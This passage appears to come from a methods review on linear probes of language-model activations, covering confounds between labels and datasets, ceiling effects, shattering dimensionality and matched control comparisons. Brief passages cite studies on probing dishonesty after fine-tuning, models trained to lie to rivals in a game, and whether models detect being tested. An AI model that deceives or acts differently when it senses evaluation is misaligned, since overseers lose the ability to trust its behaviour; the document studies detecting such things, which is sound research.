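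The shared feature can come from the model's training instead of the text. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained one copy of a model on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then used a probe to separate their activations. AUROC reached 1.000 for four of the five models, and keeping each question in one fold lowered it by at most 0.019 across all five. But when Zolfaghari trained two copies on random subsets that did not differ in honesty, grouped probes still separated them with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00, because training had changed each copy's activations in a way that carried over to new questions.

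Zolfaghari found that this trace and the honesty direction were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05, and took this as some evidence that they were distinct. But training may leave a different trace in each pair of copies. The trace that separates the two control copies could then be nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction even if the honesty probe relies entirely on the trace that separates the honest and dishonest copies.

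The honesty direction scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 questions, which Zolfaghari attributes to its dependence on surface wording. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the probes' AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU, a set of exam questions with entirely different wording. A trace of the training process could explain the transfer to MMLU but not the failure on paraphrases.

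## One language model, 164 concepts, and probe accuracy near 100 percent

Probes can pass both grouped cross-validation and a shuffled-label check on almost every concept a researcher tries. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) reports this result for OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 24 layers and a residual stream of 2,240 dimensions. The 164 concepts were elements of Python, such as the `for` loop and the built-in function `len`.

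For each concept, a program generated two sets of short Python texts. In set A, the concept has its normal role, so the set for the `for` loop contains working loops. In set B, the same word appears inside a comment, a quoted string, a docstring (text that documents a function) or a longer name. For 18 concepts, set B also includes a few texts in which the word has another grammatical role, such as the `for` in the comprehension `[x * 2 for x in prices]`, which builds a list in one line.

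Each set has 1,440 prompts, made from eight "cores". A core fixes the shape of the code, such as what a loop runs over and what its body does. The program varied the names and the surrounding lines, using rates measured in 253,398 public Python files. The probe used the activation at the concept's first token in one layer. Each test fold contained only cores absent from training.

| Training tokens | Median accuracy, A against B | Two roles of one word | Median margin |
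|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.653 | 0.68–0.75 | 3.2 |
| 4.2 billion | 0.998 | 0.999 | 13.8 |
| 84 billion | 0.999 | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2 trillion | 0.999 | 0.999 | 14.8 |

With shuffled labels, accuracy was 0.50. On the trained checkpoints, 145 to 148 of the 164 concepts reached 0.99 or more, and the lowest score was 0.902. The third column shows a contrast that Wilam expected to be harder, such as the `for` of a loop against the `for` of a comprehension, but the median AUROC for A against B was still 1.000.

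Accuracy had almost no room to rise after the first trained checkpoint, which comes 0.2 percent of the way through the training tokens. The difference between accuracies of 0.998 and 0.999 is one error in 1,000 prompts, which is too small to rank concepts, layers or checkpoints, or to compare a concept with a control.

### Why the probes generalise

Probe accuracy of 99.9 percent on held-out cores means that sets A and B differ in some way that carries over to new code. A perfect fit to the training data would be weak evidence of such a difference, because each concept has only 2,880 prompts in 2,240 dimensions.

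Wilam measured several unintended differences between the two sets. For eight compound statements, such as `if` and `while`, the program was supposed to keep the frequency of each neighbouring construct within 15 percentage points across the sets, but the largest gap for each statement was between 19 and 68 points. With a gap of 68 points, a classifier that checked only for that one construct would be 84 percent accurate. OpenCoder processes text from left to right, so a probe could use the neighbouring construct only if it came before the word.

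The amount of surrounding code also differed slightly between the two sets. In each half of the data, the `for` loop's set A had 240 prompts at each of three padding levels, while set B had 175, 262 and 283. A probe that detected only the padding level would be 54.5 percent accurate.

None of these gaps could produce 99.9 percent on its own. A more likely explanation is that about 98 percent of the B prompts put the word in a comment, string, docstring or name. The model has to track opening quotation marks and comment signs to predict code, so a single direction that separates working code from other text might separate A from B for most of the concepts. The 164 results would then be far from independent. Testing the `for` probe on the `while` prompts would show how much the probes have in common.

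This can't explain the result for loops and comprehensions, because both are working code. But a loop's `for` begins a line, while a comprehension's `for` follows an expression inside brackets, so a probe that detects the start of a line would separate them. Python's grammar requires this difference, so one could count it as part of being a loop. But the same probe would also separate many other statements from expressions.

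Trained models encode many properties of this kind. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) cite a classical result that if at most k of m features are active at once, and a nonlinear decoder may read them, the number of neurons needed to store them grows only like k log(m/k). For a million features with 20 active, that is about 216 times a constant. They prove that linear decoding needs more neurons, so being readable by a linear probe is a stronger condition than being stored. Even so, two sets of text written to differ in one property will usually differ in several that the model encodes.

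### Shattering dimensionality

Neuroscientists measure how many distinctions a linear readout can make. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, used recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during a memory task to estimate how many of the possible two-way classifications of the task's conditions a linear classifier could implement. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call a linear decoder's average held-out accuracy over all ways of splitting the conditions into two equal groups its shattering dimensionality. One could also report the share of these splits for which the decoder's accuracy exceeds some threshold.

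Suppose each prompt in a set is polite or blunt, long or short, and ends in a question mark or a full stop. This gives eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to politeness, length and punctuation, and most of the others have no natural name.

If each property only added its own vector to the activations, the eight condition averages would be the corners of a box. A hyperplane could separate just 7 of the 35 groupings. These are the three named groupings and four others that each put one corner and its three neighbours on the same side.

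Now suppose condition i also adds a vector of its own, g·eᵢ, where the eᵢ are unit vectors perpendicular to each other and to the three property vectors. For any grouping with labels yᵢ = ±1, the probe w = Σᵢ yᵢeᵢ gives a prompt from condition i the score

w·x = g·yᵢ + noise.

If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every direction, its standard deviation in the score is σ√8. With g = 6σ, accuracy on new prompts is Φ(6/√8), or 98 percent, for all 35 groupings. These prompts come from the same eight conditions as the training prompts, so a probe can learn an arbitrary label for each condition, just as it can learn a coin-flip label for each template.

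A high shattering dimensionality means that the conditions remain distinct and a linear readout could support many different responses. It isn't evidence that the network treats any one grouping as a concept. In the example, 98 percent accuracy on politeness would be typical of all 35 groupings. That score would be more interesting if the unnamed groupings averaged 60 percent.

Bernardi and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether a digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. There are 35 ways to split the eight digits into two groups of four, and training had rewarded only two of them. A linear decoder read all 35 from the last hidden layer with an average accuracy of 0.96.

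They then trained the decoder on some digits and tested it on the others, a measure they call cross-condition generalisation. Only odd-even and large-small scored significantly above chance. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates the same test with coloured shapes. A decoder learns to tell red circles from red triangles and must then tell blue circles from blue triangles. In the politeness example, a researcher could train on long prompts and test on short ones.

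Bernardi and colleagues also recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that had to work out which of two sets of rules applied. Across three brain areas, shattering dimensionality was 0.70 to 0.75 before a picture appeared and 0.88 to 0.89 afterwards. In one prefrontal area, a decoder could identify the current rules with about 90 percent accuracy after the picture appeared, but its accuracy on new conditions was only at chance.

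When the monkeys made errors, cross-condition generalisation for the rules fell by 0.07 to 0.11. Ordinary decoding fell by a similar 0.05 to 0.07, but its standard errors were about three times as large and the drop was not significant. This non-significant result is weak evidence that ordinary decoding is unrelated to behaviour.

Wilam's folds hold out code shapes, a step towards cross-condition testing. A stricter version would train the probe on B prompts that use the word in comments and test it on B prompts that use the word in strings. Even this would not rule out that the probe is using some other property that separates working code from both comments and strings.

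### Measures that still vary near the ceiling

The median margin on held-out prompts rose from 3.2 in the untrained network to 16.5 at 84 billion tokens, then fell to 14.8. This final decline occurred in 149 of the 164 concepts, so it is unlikely to be noise. Shuffled labels gave margins near zero. But on separable data, the size of a probe's weights depends on its penalty and stopping rule, so margins are comparable only between probes fitted the same way. Margins may also partly reflect the scale of the activations. Wilam notes that the margin began to fall at the same point as the raw size of the model's response.

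Accuracy at the embedding layer shows how much a probe can do before the model has processed the text. In the blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to separate sentences with positive adjectives from those with negative ones. The test adjectives did not occur in training, but accuracy was 1.000 at the embedding layer, probably because words with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

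Leung then combined the adjective with negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive. Accuracy on 64 held-out prompts was 0.500 at the embedding layer and reached 1.000 by layer 8. It started at 0.500 because Leung averaged the vectors over all tokens. At the embedding layer, each word therefore adds separately to the score, and no such sum can separate an XOR pattern.

The rise shows that the model's layers combine the adjective with the negation, but not that they represent overall sentiment. The four conditions can be split evenly in only three ways, and a model that keeps all four distinct could make all three splits decodable. A useful check would be to test whether a probe can also decode the XOR of the adjective and something irrelevant to sentiment, such as the sentence's tense.

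A probe on the embedding layer would check whether Wilam's A and B prompts really use the same token. OpenCoder has different tokens for an indented `for` and one at the start of an unindented line. Wilam kept a concept only if at least 80 percent of its prompts had the same token in both sets, but applied this rule only to indented code, and one third of the A prompts are unindented. If every B prompt used the indented token, a probe could reach 67 percent accuracy from the token alone. Even 50 percent accuracy at the embedding layer would not rule out simple cues in the context, such as an earlier quotation mark, because that information reaches the word only through attention.

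The untrained network is a broader baseline because its random weights still mix in some context. Its median accuracy was 0.653, so training made the contrast much easier to read, but the gain could come from any difference between the two sets. The baseline also depends on which activations the probe uses. For 31 concepts, Wilam trained probes on the 6,144 hidden units of an MLP block, and their median accuracy in the untrained network was 0.802.

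A learning curve would show how much training data each probe needs to reach the ceiling. With eight cores, the researcher could train on one, two, four and then seven. Two concepts that both score 0.999 with seven cores might differ considerably with one. As with description length, an easily learned confound could produce the same curve as the concept.

The effect of removing neurons also kept changing after probe accuracy had levelled off. A companion paper, *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), tested 16 concepts whose grammar requires a particular token to follow, and removed the neurons that responded most strongly to each. This raised the model's loss on those tokens more than removing a random set did. The difference was 0.06 nats at 4 billion training tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at 2 trillion (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The model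 therefore came to rely more on these neurons while probe accuracy hardly changed.

### Wilam's alternative to a probe

Wilam proposes measuring the neurons directly, without training a classifier. For each of the model's 147,456 MLP neurons, the method subtracts the average response to B from the average response to A, then divides the difference by how much that neuron normally varies at similar positions in ordinary Python code. The resulting list is the "calibrated concept profile". Wilam generated all the prompts twice and used the distance between the two profiles as a unit of noise.

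The main argument for the profile is that it still distinguishes concepts when probe accuracy can't. For each concept, the comparison uses the 5 percent of neurons with the largest values. Two random sets of this size would share 5 percent of their neurons. The two versions of the `for` loop's set share 87 percent, while the sets for loops and comprehensions share only 25 to 27 percent. The profile also identifies specific neurons, which a researcher can remove, and it can show changes over as few as 1,000 training steps.

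Comparing the overlap between two profiles with the accuracy of one probe is a little unfair. Researchers can also compare the directions of two probes, as Ying and colleagues do, and the similarity between those directions need not saturate. The evidence for the profile comes from one model and one programming language, with a median prompt length of 55 tokens. Changing the mix of names, scopes and other surroundings moved the typical profile by 2.34 noise units, and a coarser definition of "similar positions" changed which neurons ranked highest.

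Because the profile is a difference of means, it also shares a probe's weakness when A and B differ in unintended ways. Wilam points out that multiplying the profile by the inverse covariance gives Marks and Tegmark's corrected difference-of-means probe. For Python's `with` statement, reweighting B to match the neighbouring constructs in A replaced 23 percent of the top-ranked neurons, while two draws of the same kind of prompts differed in 6 to 8 percent.

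## Reasoning types that coincided with dataset formats

Wilam could reweight the prompts for Python's `with` statement because the neighbouring constructs occurred in both sets. Reweighting is impossible when each label comes from a single dataset, because the label and the dataset always change together.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, used such a design to test whether a language model represents deduction, induction and abduction differently. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. For each type of reasoning, they took 250 questions from one benchmark and gave them to Qwen3-14B, a model with 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions.

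| Benchmark | Label | Task | Options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | Logic questions about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | Science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| αNLI | Abductive | Choosing the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

The labels are based on each benchmark's intended purpose, not on an analysis of each question. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that ARC questions may involve a mix of reasoning types.

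### One label with two names

A logistic probe predicted the reasoning type from the activation at the last token of each prompt. Its cross-validated accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100 percent at layer 32. A permutation test gave p < 0.0002, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. An identical probe trained to predict which dataset each prompt came from also scored 100 percent.

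The dataset probe adds no information, because it used the same activations and the same three groups of questions as the reasoning-type probe, with only the group names changed. Grouped cross-validation could not have helped, since holding out a dataset would remove every training example of one reasoning type.

Sahoo and colleagues then dropped αNLI and compared only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options. The probe still separated them almost perfectly, so the number of options was not its only cue. But the two benchmarks also differ in vocabulary and layout. The layout differs because the prompt left out the context field for ARC questions when the context overlapped with the question.

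The paper reports that a classifier using only the number of options scored 33.3 percent. That figure looks wrong, because labeling every two-option question abductive and every four-option question deductive gets 500 of the 750 right, or 66.7 percent.

In their main test, Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression to predict each activation from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent for both reasoning type and dataset, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

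### Why accuracy had to fall

The regression encodes the dataset as three 0/1 variables. With no penalty, its best prediction from these variables is each dataset's average activation, so subtracting that prediction gives all three datasets an average of zero. The number of options is constant within each dataset, so it adds nothing. Response length only removes some further variation.

Each dataset is also a reasoning type, so the three types now have the same average as well. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that linear predictors can't beat a constant guess on any convex loss if and only if all the classes have the same mean. The logistic loss is convex, so for any weights w and any class k,

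E[L(w·x + b, k)] ≥ L(w·μₖ + b, k),

where the expectation is over the items in class k and μₖ is their mean. If every μₖ equals the overall mean μ, the right-hand side is the loss from giving every item the same score, w·μ + b. Setting w to zero therefore does at least as well as any other choice.

The ridge penalty changes this very little. With 250 questions per dataset and a penalty of 1, the regression would leave 1/251, or 0.4 percent, of each dataset's distance from the overall mean.

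The guarantee does not quite extend to accuracy and AUROC, because they are not convex losses, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out for AUROC. Suppose 90 percent of one class scores +1 and the rest −9, while 90 percent of the other class scores −1 and the rest +9. Both classes average zero, but a threshold at zero classifies 90 percent of items correctly. A logistic probe trained on plenty of data would not produce these scores, because giving every item the same score has a lower loss. The probe's fall to chance was therefore almost guaranteed, whatever had caused the differences between the class averages.

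In the politeness example, suppose all the polite prompts come from one file and all the blunt ones from another, and the model has a direction that represents politeness perfectly. Subtracting each file's average activation removes that direction's contribution to the gap between the files, and a logistic probe drops to chance. The probe would also drop to chance if the model represented only the file, so the result doesn't distinguish the two cases.

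Probe accuracy would be 100 percent before the regression and about 33 percent after it whether the model represented reasoning types or only the dataset. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, and Qwen3-14B may still represent reasoning type.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that regressing out the dataset variables may remove genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. Accuracy might well stay high, since the probe easily separated the two four-option benchmarks, but the remaining difference could come from either vocabulary or reasoning.

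They also attribute the shape of each group to format. The activations have an estimated intrinsic dimensionality (roughly, the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points vary) of 20.6 for deduction, 28.5 for induction and 33.6 for abduction. But subtracting one vector from all the activations in a dataset leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the regression provides little evidence about these differences.

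Two further experiments don't settle the question. In the first, Sahoo and colleagues added the difference between two types' average activations while the model answered up to 15 questions it had previously got wrong. This corrected 40.0 percent of them, compared with an average of 31.7 percent for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With 15 questions, the gap between 40.0 and 31.7 percent is little more than one question, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

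In the second, they compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the label in 42.5 percent of cases, which they interpret as a sign that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. But with several hundred answers, that is about five standard errors above the 33.3 percent expected by chance. The written reasoning seems to vary with the dataset, though differences in subject matter could explain this.

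### When removing a confound is informative

Removing the dataset averages can be informative if both labels occur in both datasets. Suppose changing the reasoning type shifts the average activation by r, changing the dataset shifts it by s, and the two effects add. Suppose also that a researcher has 250 deductive and 250 abductive questions.

| Overlap of label and dataset | Deductive: dataset 1 / dataset 2 | Abductive: dataset 1 / dataset 2 | Gap between labels | Gap after removing dataset averages |
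|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 250 / 0 | 0 / 250 | r + s | 0 |
| Partial | 200 / 50 | 50 / 200 | r + 0.6s | 0.64r |
| None | 125 / 125 | 125 / 125 | r | r |

With partial overlap, 80 percent of deductive questions and 20 percent of abductive ones come from dataset 1. The difference between these shares, φ = 0.6, is the fraction of s included in the original gap. Subtracting each dataset's average removes s and leaves a gap of (1 − φ²)r. Some of r is lost because dataset 1 contains more deductive questions, so its average partly reflects their reasoning type. If a probe still beats chance after the subtraction, the labels differ in some way that the dataset does not explain, and if it doesn't, r is probably small. With complete overlap, φ is 1 and the remaining gap is zero whatever r is.

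Matching makes this failure easier to notice. The researcher could keep 50 questions from each of the four combinations, which leaves 200 of the original 500. If each reasoning type appeared in only one format, she would have no matched questions, whereas regression would still return an accuracy. Matching also discards data when the groups share only a narrow range of values. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on strength, which discards much of the data at the high and low ends.

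Regression also assumes that the dataset shifts both labels by the same vector. If the dataset also changes the shape of the distribution, subtracting averages can create a new cue. *Confound-leakage* (2022) simulated a feature related to the target only through a binary confound. After the regression, most feature values from one group fell in the gaps between values from the other, so a nonlinear model could still tell the groups apart. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) recommends checking for such leaks by shuffling the features and testing whether predictions still beat chance, but this check missed the leak in the 2022 simulation.

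The regression should use only the training folds. Suppose a researcher instead subtracts averages computed from all 250 questions in a class, then trains on 200 and tests on 50. The 250 residuals sum to zero, so the average training residual is minus one quarter of the average test residual. A difference-of-means probe then tends to misclassify the test questions, which can push accuracy below chance. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) traces a similar below-chance result in neuroimaging to a design that balanced trial order across the whole experiment but not within each fold.

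Fomin's malicious prompts are a real case of partial overlap, since six of the 17 datasets contained both malicious and harmless prompts. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the raw activations with 89.1 percent accuracy. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset and retrained the probe for malicious prompts. The probe's average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, but its accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference to the average. The dataset directions apparently contained some of the signal that separates malicious prompts from harmless ones, which is expected because most of the datasets have only one label.

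### Crossing the label with the source

If the overlap is complete, the researcher needs new data in which the label and the source vary separately. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, from its prompt. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. For allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give (Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing"), so a probe trained only on these trials could represent either.

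One set of models, trained from Gemma-2-9B, lied to rivals every time. When Jayabahu applied the ally-only probe to rival trials, its AUROC was 0.006 for the true bit and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. The training labels had not determined which property the probe would track in a new situation.

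Adding rival trials with truth labels raised the AUROC to 1.000 in all these models. This also made the training set about twice as large, and Jayabahu did not compare sets of equal size, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of that bit.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separately varied whether a prompt came from a test of the model or from ordinary use, and whether it was written as a benchmark question or as conversation. A probe trained on standard benchmarks and casual user prompts learned the format instead of the source. It classified 94.5 percent of user prompts as tests after another model had rewritten them as benchmark questions, and it classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests. A probe trained on all four combinations of source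 and format classified 7.2 percent of the rewritten user prompts and 100 percent of the conversational test prompts as tests.

This ruled out format alone as an explanation, but the label still coincided with the source. Both sets of user prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, while the test prompts came from other datasets. The second probe could therefore have learned to recognise ShareGPT's content in either format.

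### A comparison that could decide

A better design would use several datasets for each reasoning type. Deduction could include LogiQA 2.0 and FOLIO, and abduction could include αNLI and AbductionRules, all of which Sahoo and colleagues cite. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) lists others, such as ZebraLogic for deduction, DEER and InductionBench for induction, and CauseLogics for abduction. Formats should also vary within each type, because if only the abductive datasets had two options, a probe could pass every test by detecting the number of options.

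To compare deduction with abduction, the researcher might use four datasets for each. She would train the probe on three of each type, test it on the remaining one of each, and repeat this for all 16 test pairs. The probe could then no longer succeed by recognising a familiar dataset. To test for significance, she should reassign labels to whole datasets, as she would with templates. With this method, she needs at least four datasets per type to reach the 0.05 threshold.

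In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth transferred to the others but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on a dataset that separated the truth from what the user expected.

She should also train probes to distinguish datasets of the same reasoning type, such as LogiQA and FOLIO. If these probes also score 100 percent, a score of 100 percent between LogiQA and αNLI is not evidence of a difference in reasoning. Accuracy could then be too close to its maximum to compare the pairs, but the distances between their average activations would still vary.

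Suppose each dataset's average activation is the sum of a vector for its reasoning type and a vector for the dataset itself. Each dataset vector has a squared length of 100 and is perpendicular to the other dataset vectors and to the difference between types. Two datasets of the same type are then a squared distance of 200 apart. If the difference between types has a squared length of 20, two datasets of different types are 220 apart, and the excess of 20 comes from reasoning type. Sahoo and colleagues had only one dataset per type, so they could measure distances between types but had no same-type distance to subtract. Real dataset vectors differ in length, so a researcher would need to average over many pairs.

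Another option is to vary the reasoning type within a single source. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) introduces LogiEval, which contains 6,235 questions from exams such as the LSAT and GMAT. The questions come in several formats and cover deductive, inductive, analogical and abductive reasoning. The reasoning types could still coincide with particular exams, so a researcher should first count the questions for each combination of exam, format and reasoning type.

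*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the closest match, with 216 abductive problems and 216 deductive ones built from the same sets of terms. A deduction might go from "All ravens are black" and "These birds are ravens" to "These birds are black". The corresponding abduction swaps the last two sentences, so the vocabulary is identical. A researcher would have to exclude invalid deductions such as inferring "These birds are ravens" from "These birds are black", because the same inference is a reasonable guess in abduction. Sentence order would still reveal the type, so a probe trained on these pairs might learn only the order. If a probe trained on the larger benchmarks succeeded on these pairs, its success would be harder to explain by vocabulary or source.

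## Comparing a target concept with a matched control concept

When a study has several datasets of each reasoning type, the distance between two datasets of the same type gives a baseline for the distance between types. With a contrast arm, the researcher can extend this idea to any concept by subtracting the score for an unrelated control concept from the score for the target.

"Contrast arm" is not a standard term. *Learning to Read Out* has a "matched-control analysis", and *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) uses "nuisance-matched" controls. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) swaps one arithmetic operation for another and calls this an "operation swap". The subtraction has the same form as selectivity, but the control labels mark a real difference between texts instead of being random.

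### Building the two arms

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model separates courteous from curt requests more easily than it separates other texts that differ to a similar degree. All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Her target concept is courtesy and her control concept is time of day. She writes 20 frames, such as "How many people live in ...?", and gives each frame four endings of its own:

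| Arm | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Target: courtesy | "Thank you for answering this question." | "Stop stalling and answer this question." |
| Control: time of day | "Breakfast conversation brought up this question." | "Bedtime reading has raised this question." |

Ten city names fill each frame, so each arm has 20 groups and 200 prompts per set. All four endings have six words, and the two endings in each pair share two of them. They also finish with the same words, which matters because the probe reads the last token. Each frame has different endings, so holding out a frame also holds out its endings. A probe therefore can't succeed just by associating "breakfast" with set A.

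Before running the model, she trains a classifier on word counts alone, using the same folds. If it scores 0.80 on courtesy and 0.60 on time of day, the courtesy endings probably repeat telltale words such as "thank" more often, and she rewrites them. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires two controls for its own probes: a task with random labels and, in a check like hers, the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the sets.

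Strength of wording is harder to match. "Stop stalling" is openly rude, so a control ending that only hints at the time of day would make the control arm too difficult. She could ask readers to rate how clearly each ending expresses its side of the contrast, then choose endings that give the two arms similar average ratings.

A researcher could also use the same sentences for the target and control concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) generates sentences from a grammar and labels each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. To compare voice with tense, a researcher could run the pipeline twice on the same activations and change only the labels. The sample size and overall vocabulary would then be identical. But the two sets of labels could still differ in how strongly they correlate with other properties, such as sentence length. Passive sentences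 tend to be longer than active ones, while past and present sentences are about equally long.

The target and control probes must be trained and evaluated the same way, with the same token position, cross-validation folds, penalty grid and rule for choosing a layer. If a researcher searches 32 layers for the best score on the target concept, such as courtesy, she must also search 32 layers for the best score on the control concept, such as time of day.

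*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) shows how an unmatched detail can produce a result. It proposes taking a concept's direction from a layer just after the direction has stopped rotating, instead of from the layer where the classes are furthest apart. Across 17 concepts and 29 models, the proposed layers did better in 341 of 493 cases, but they were also deeper in the network. Against control layers at matched depth, they did better in only 263 of 493 cases (p = 0.456), so the advantage probably came from depth.

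### Four possible results

With S standing for a separability measure such as AUROC, the excess is

E = S(target) − S(control).

If both probes score 0.98, courtesy is no easier to read than time of day. The model may still represent courtesy, but the high score is not evidence of anything specific to courtesy. Such ties are probably common, since Wilam's probes scored close to the maximum on almost all of 164 Python concepts. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) derived a direction for pleasant against unpleasant emotion from a model's activations on short stories. The same method produced a working direction for each of 20 other concepts, 17 of them with an AUROC above 0.95.

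Yen found the same pattern with probes trained directly on model-written claims. The probes separated claims that contradicted the source text from legitimate ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. But probes scored 1.00 on a control task that used only legitimate claims, where the label was the version of a biography each claim came from. A high AUROC for contradiction was therefore unremarkable on this data.

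If both arms score about 0.55, the problem may be the pipeline. A probe that can't distinguish breakfast from bedtime could be reading the wrong layer or token, so we can conclude little about the model from its failure on courtesy. Shalev Merin found an extreme case with a digit copied from a maths question. A standard probe at the last prompt token identified the digit only 12 to 27 percent of the time, where guessing gives 10 percent. But when Shalev Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit and subtracted their average activation, probes identified the digit in new questions with an average accuracy of 79 to 88 percent in three of the four models, and 92 to 97 percent in the fourth.

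If courtesy scores 0.90 and time of day 0.70, the excess is evidence for courtesy, provided the two arms are otherwise comparable. Yen gives a partial example, in which a probe trained on conflict data distinguished recalled years from copied false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer. The same probe scored only 0.665 on claims that either added recalled details or copied the text, with no conflict. This suggests that the probe detects more than recall, but the contrasts also differ in content and sample size, and Yen treats the comparison as only indicative. After correction, the 0.98 score also failed to beat the scores of random directions that followed the covariance of the claims' activations.

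If the control scores higher than the target, the control may be too easy, or the model may represent courtesy only weakly, so a negative excess does not show that the model does not represent courtesy at all.

### The assumption behind the subtraction

Suppose each arm's score is the sum of a contribution c from its concept and a contribution b from incidental differences such as length and word choice. The excess is then

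E = (c_target − c_control) + (b_target − b_control).

The excess measures the concepts only if the second bracket is zero. This means that differences between set A and set B other than the concepts themselves must contribute equally to both arms, though they don't have to be the same differences in each arm.

Economists make a similar assumption in a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the town of Northport raises its bus fares and neighbouring Southport does not. Ridership falls by 8 percent in Northport and 5 percent in Southport. The estimated effect of the fare rise is a fall of 3 percentage points, which is correct only if Northport's ridership would also have fallen by 5 percent without it. This is called the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the fare rise, but economists can check whether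 ridership in the two towns moved together in earlier years.

A researcher can run a similar check by testing both arms where the target concept cannot contribute, such as with the word-count classifier or a network with random weights. If the courtesy arm already scores higher there, its incidental differences are probably easier to detect than the control arm's.

The analogy is limited because Southport had no fare rise, whereas the control arm has a concept of its own. If the model represents courtesy and time of day equally well, the excess is zero. A positive excess can therefore show that a target is easier to read than an ordinary concept, but an excess of zero doesn't mean the model fails to represent the target.

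### A test with memorised licences

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* used two arms to study whether a model's memorisation of a text can be detected from its activations. The target arm compared memorised texts, such as the MIT software licence, with paraphrases that the model could not reproduce. The control arm compared these paraphrases with a second set. The model had memorised neither set, so a probe could separate them only by wording. Both arms tested the probe on a source text excluded from its training.

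In the middle layers, control accuracy reached about 0.7 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 for Mistral-7B. Without the control arm, it would have been easy to mistake this for a sign of memorisation. Averaged over layers, target accuracy exceeded control accuracy by 0.347 for Pythia-70M, 0.191 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.297 for Mistral-7B.

These differences overstate the effect of memorisation if the wording differs more consistently in the target arm, as the example texts suggest it might. The MIT licence begins by granting permission, while its first paraphrase denies permission and its second withholds authorisation. A probe could use the difference between granting and refusing in the target arm, but not in the control arm.

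A Pythia-70M with random weights has memorised nothing, so its excess should be about zero if the target and control arms are well matched. Its average excess was 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model on the same seven texts. Nearly three fifths of the average excess therefore appears without any training, which means the two arms differ in something other than memorisation.

The pattern across layers is better evidence. In the untrained network, the excess peaked at 0.327 in the first layer and fell to −0.042 in the last. In the trained network, it peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer and was still 0.241 in the last. The wording differences that a random network preserves can't easily explain the trained network's excess in later layers.

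Subtracting the untrained excess from the trained excess leaves 0.135 on average, but this second subtraction assumes that training doesn't make the wording itself easier for a probe to read. That assumption is probably wrong, because training made Wilam's contrasts, with all their incidental differences, much easier to read.

### The choice of scale

The size of an excess also depends on how the researcher measures separability. Suppose she has these AUROCs from two layers:

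| Layer | Target AUROC | Control AUROC | Difference | Target d′ | Control d′ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.040 | 2.66 | 2.09 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 4.37 | 3.29 | 1.08 |

The raw difference is more than four times as large at layer 10. But d′, another name for the signal-to-noise ratio in Ying and colleagues' formula for AUROC, gives the larger difference at layer 20. For bell-curve scores with equal spread, inverting that formula gives

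d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

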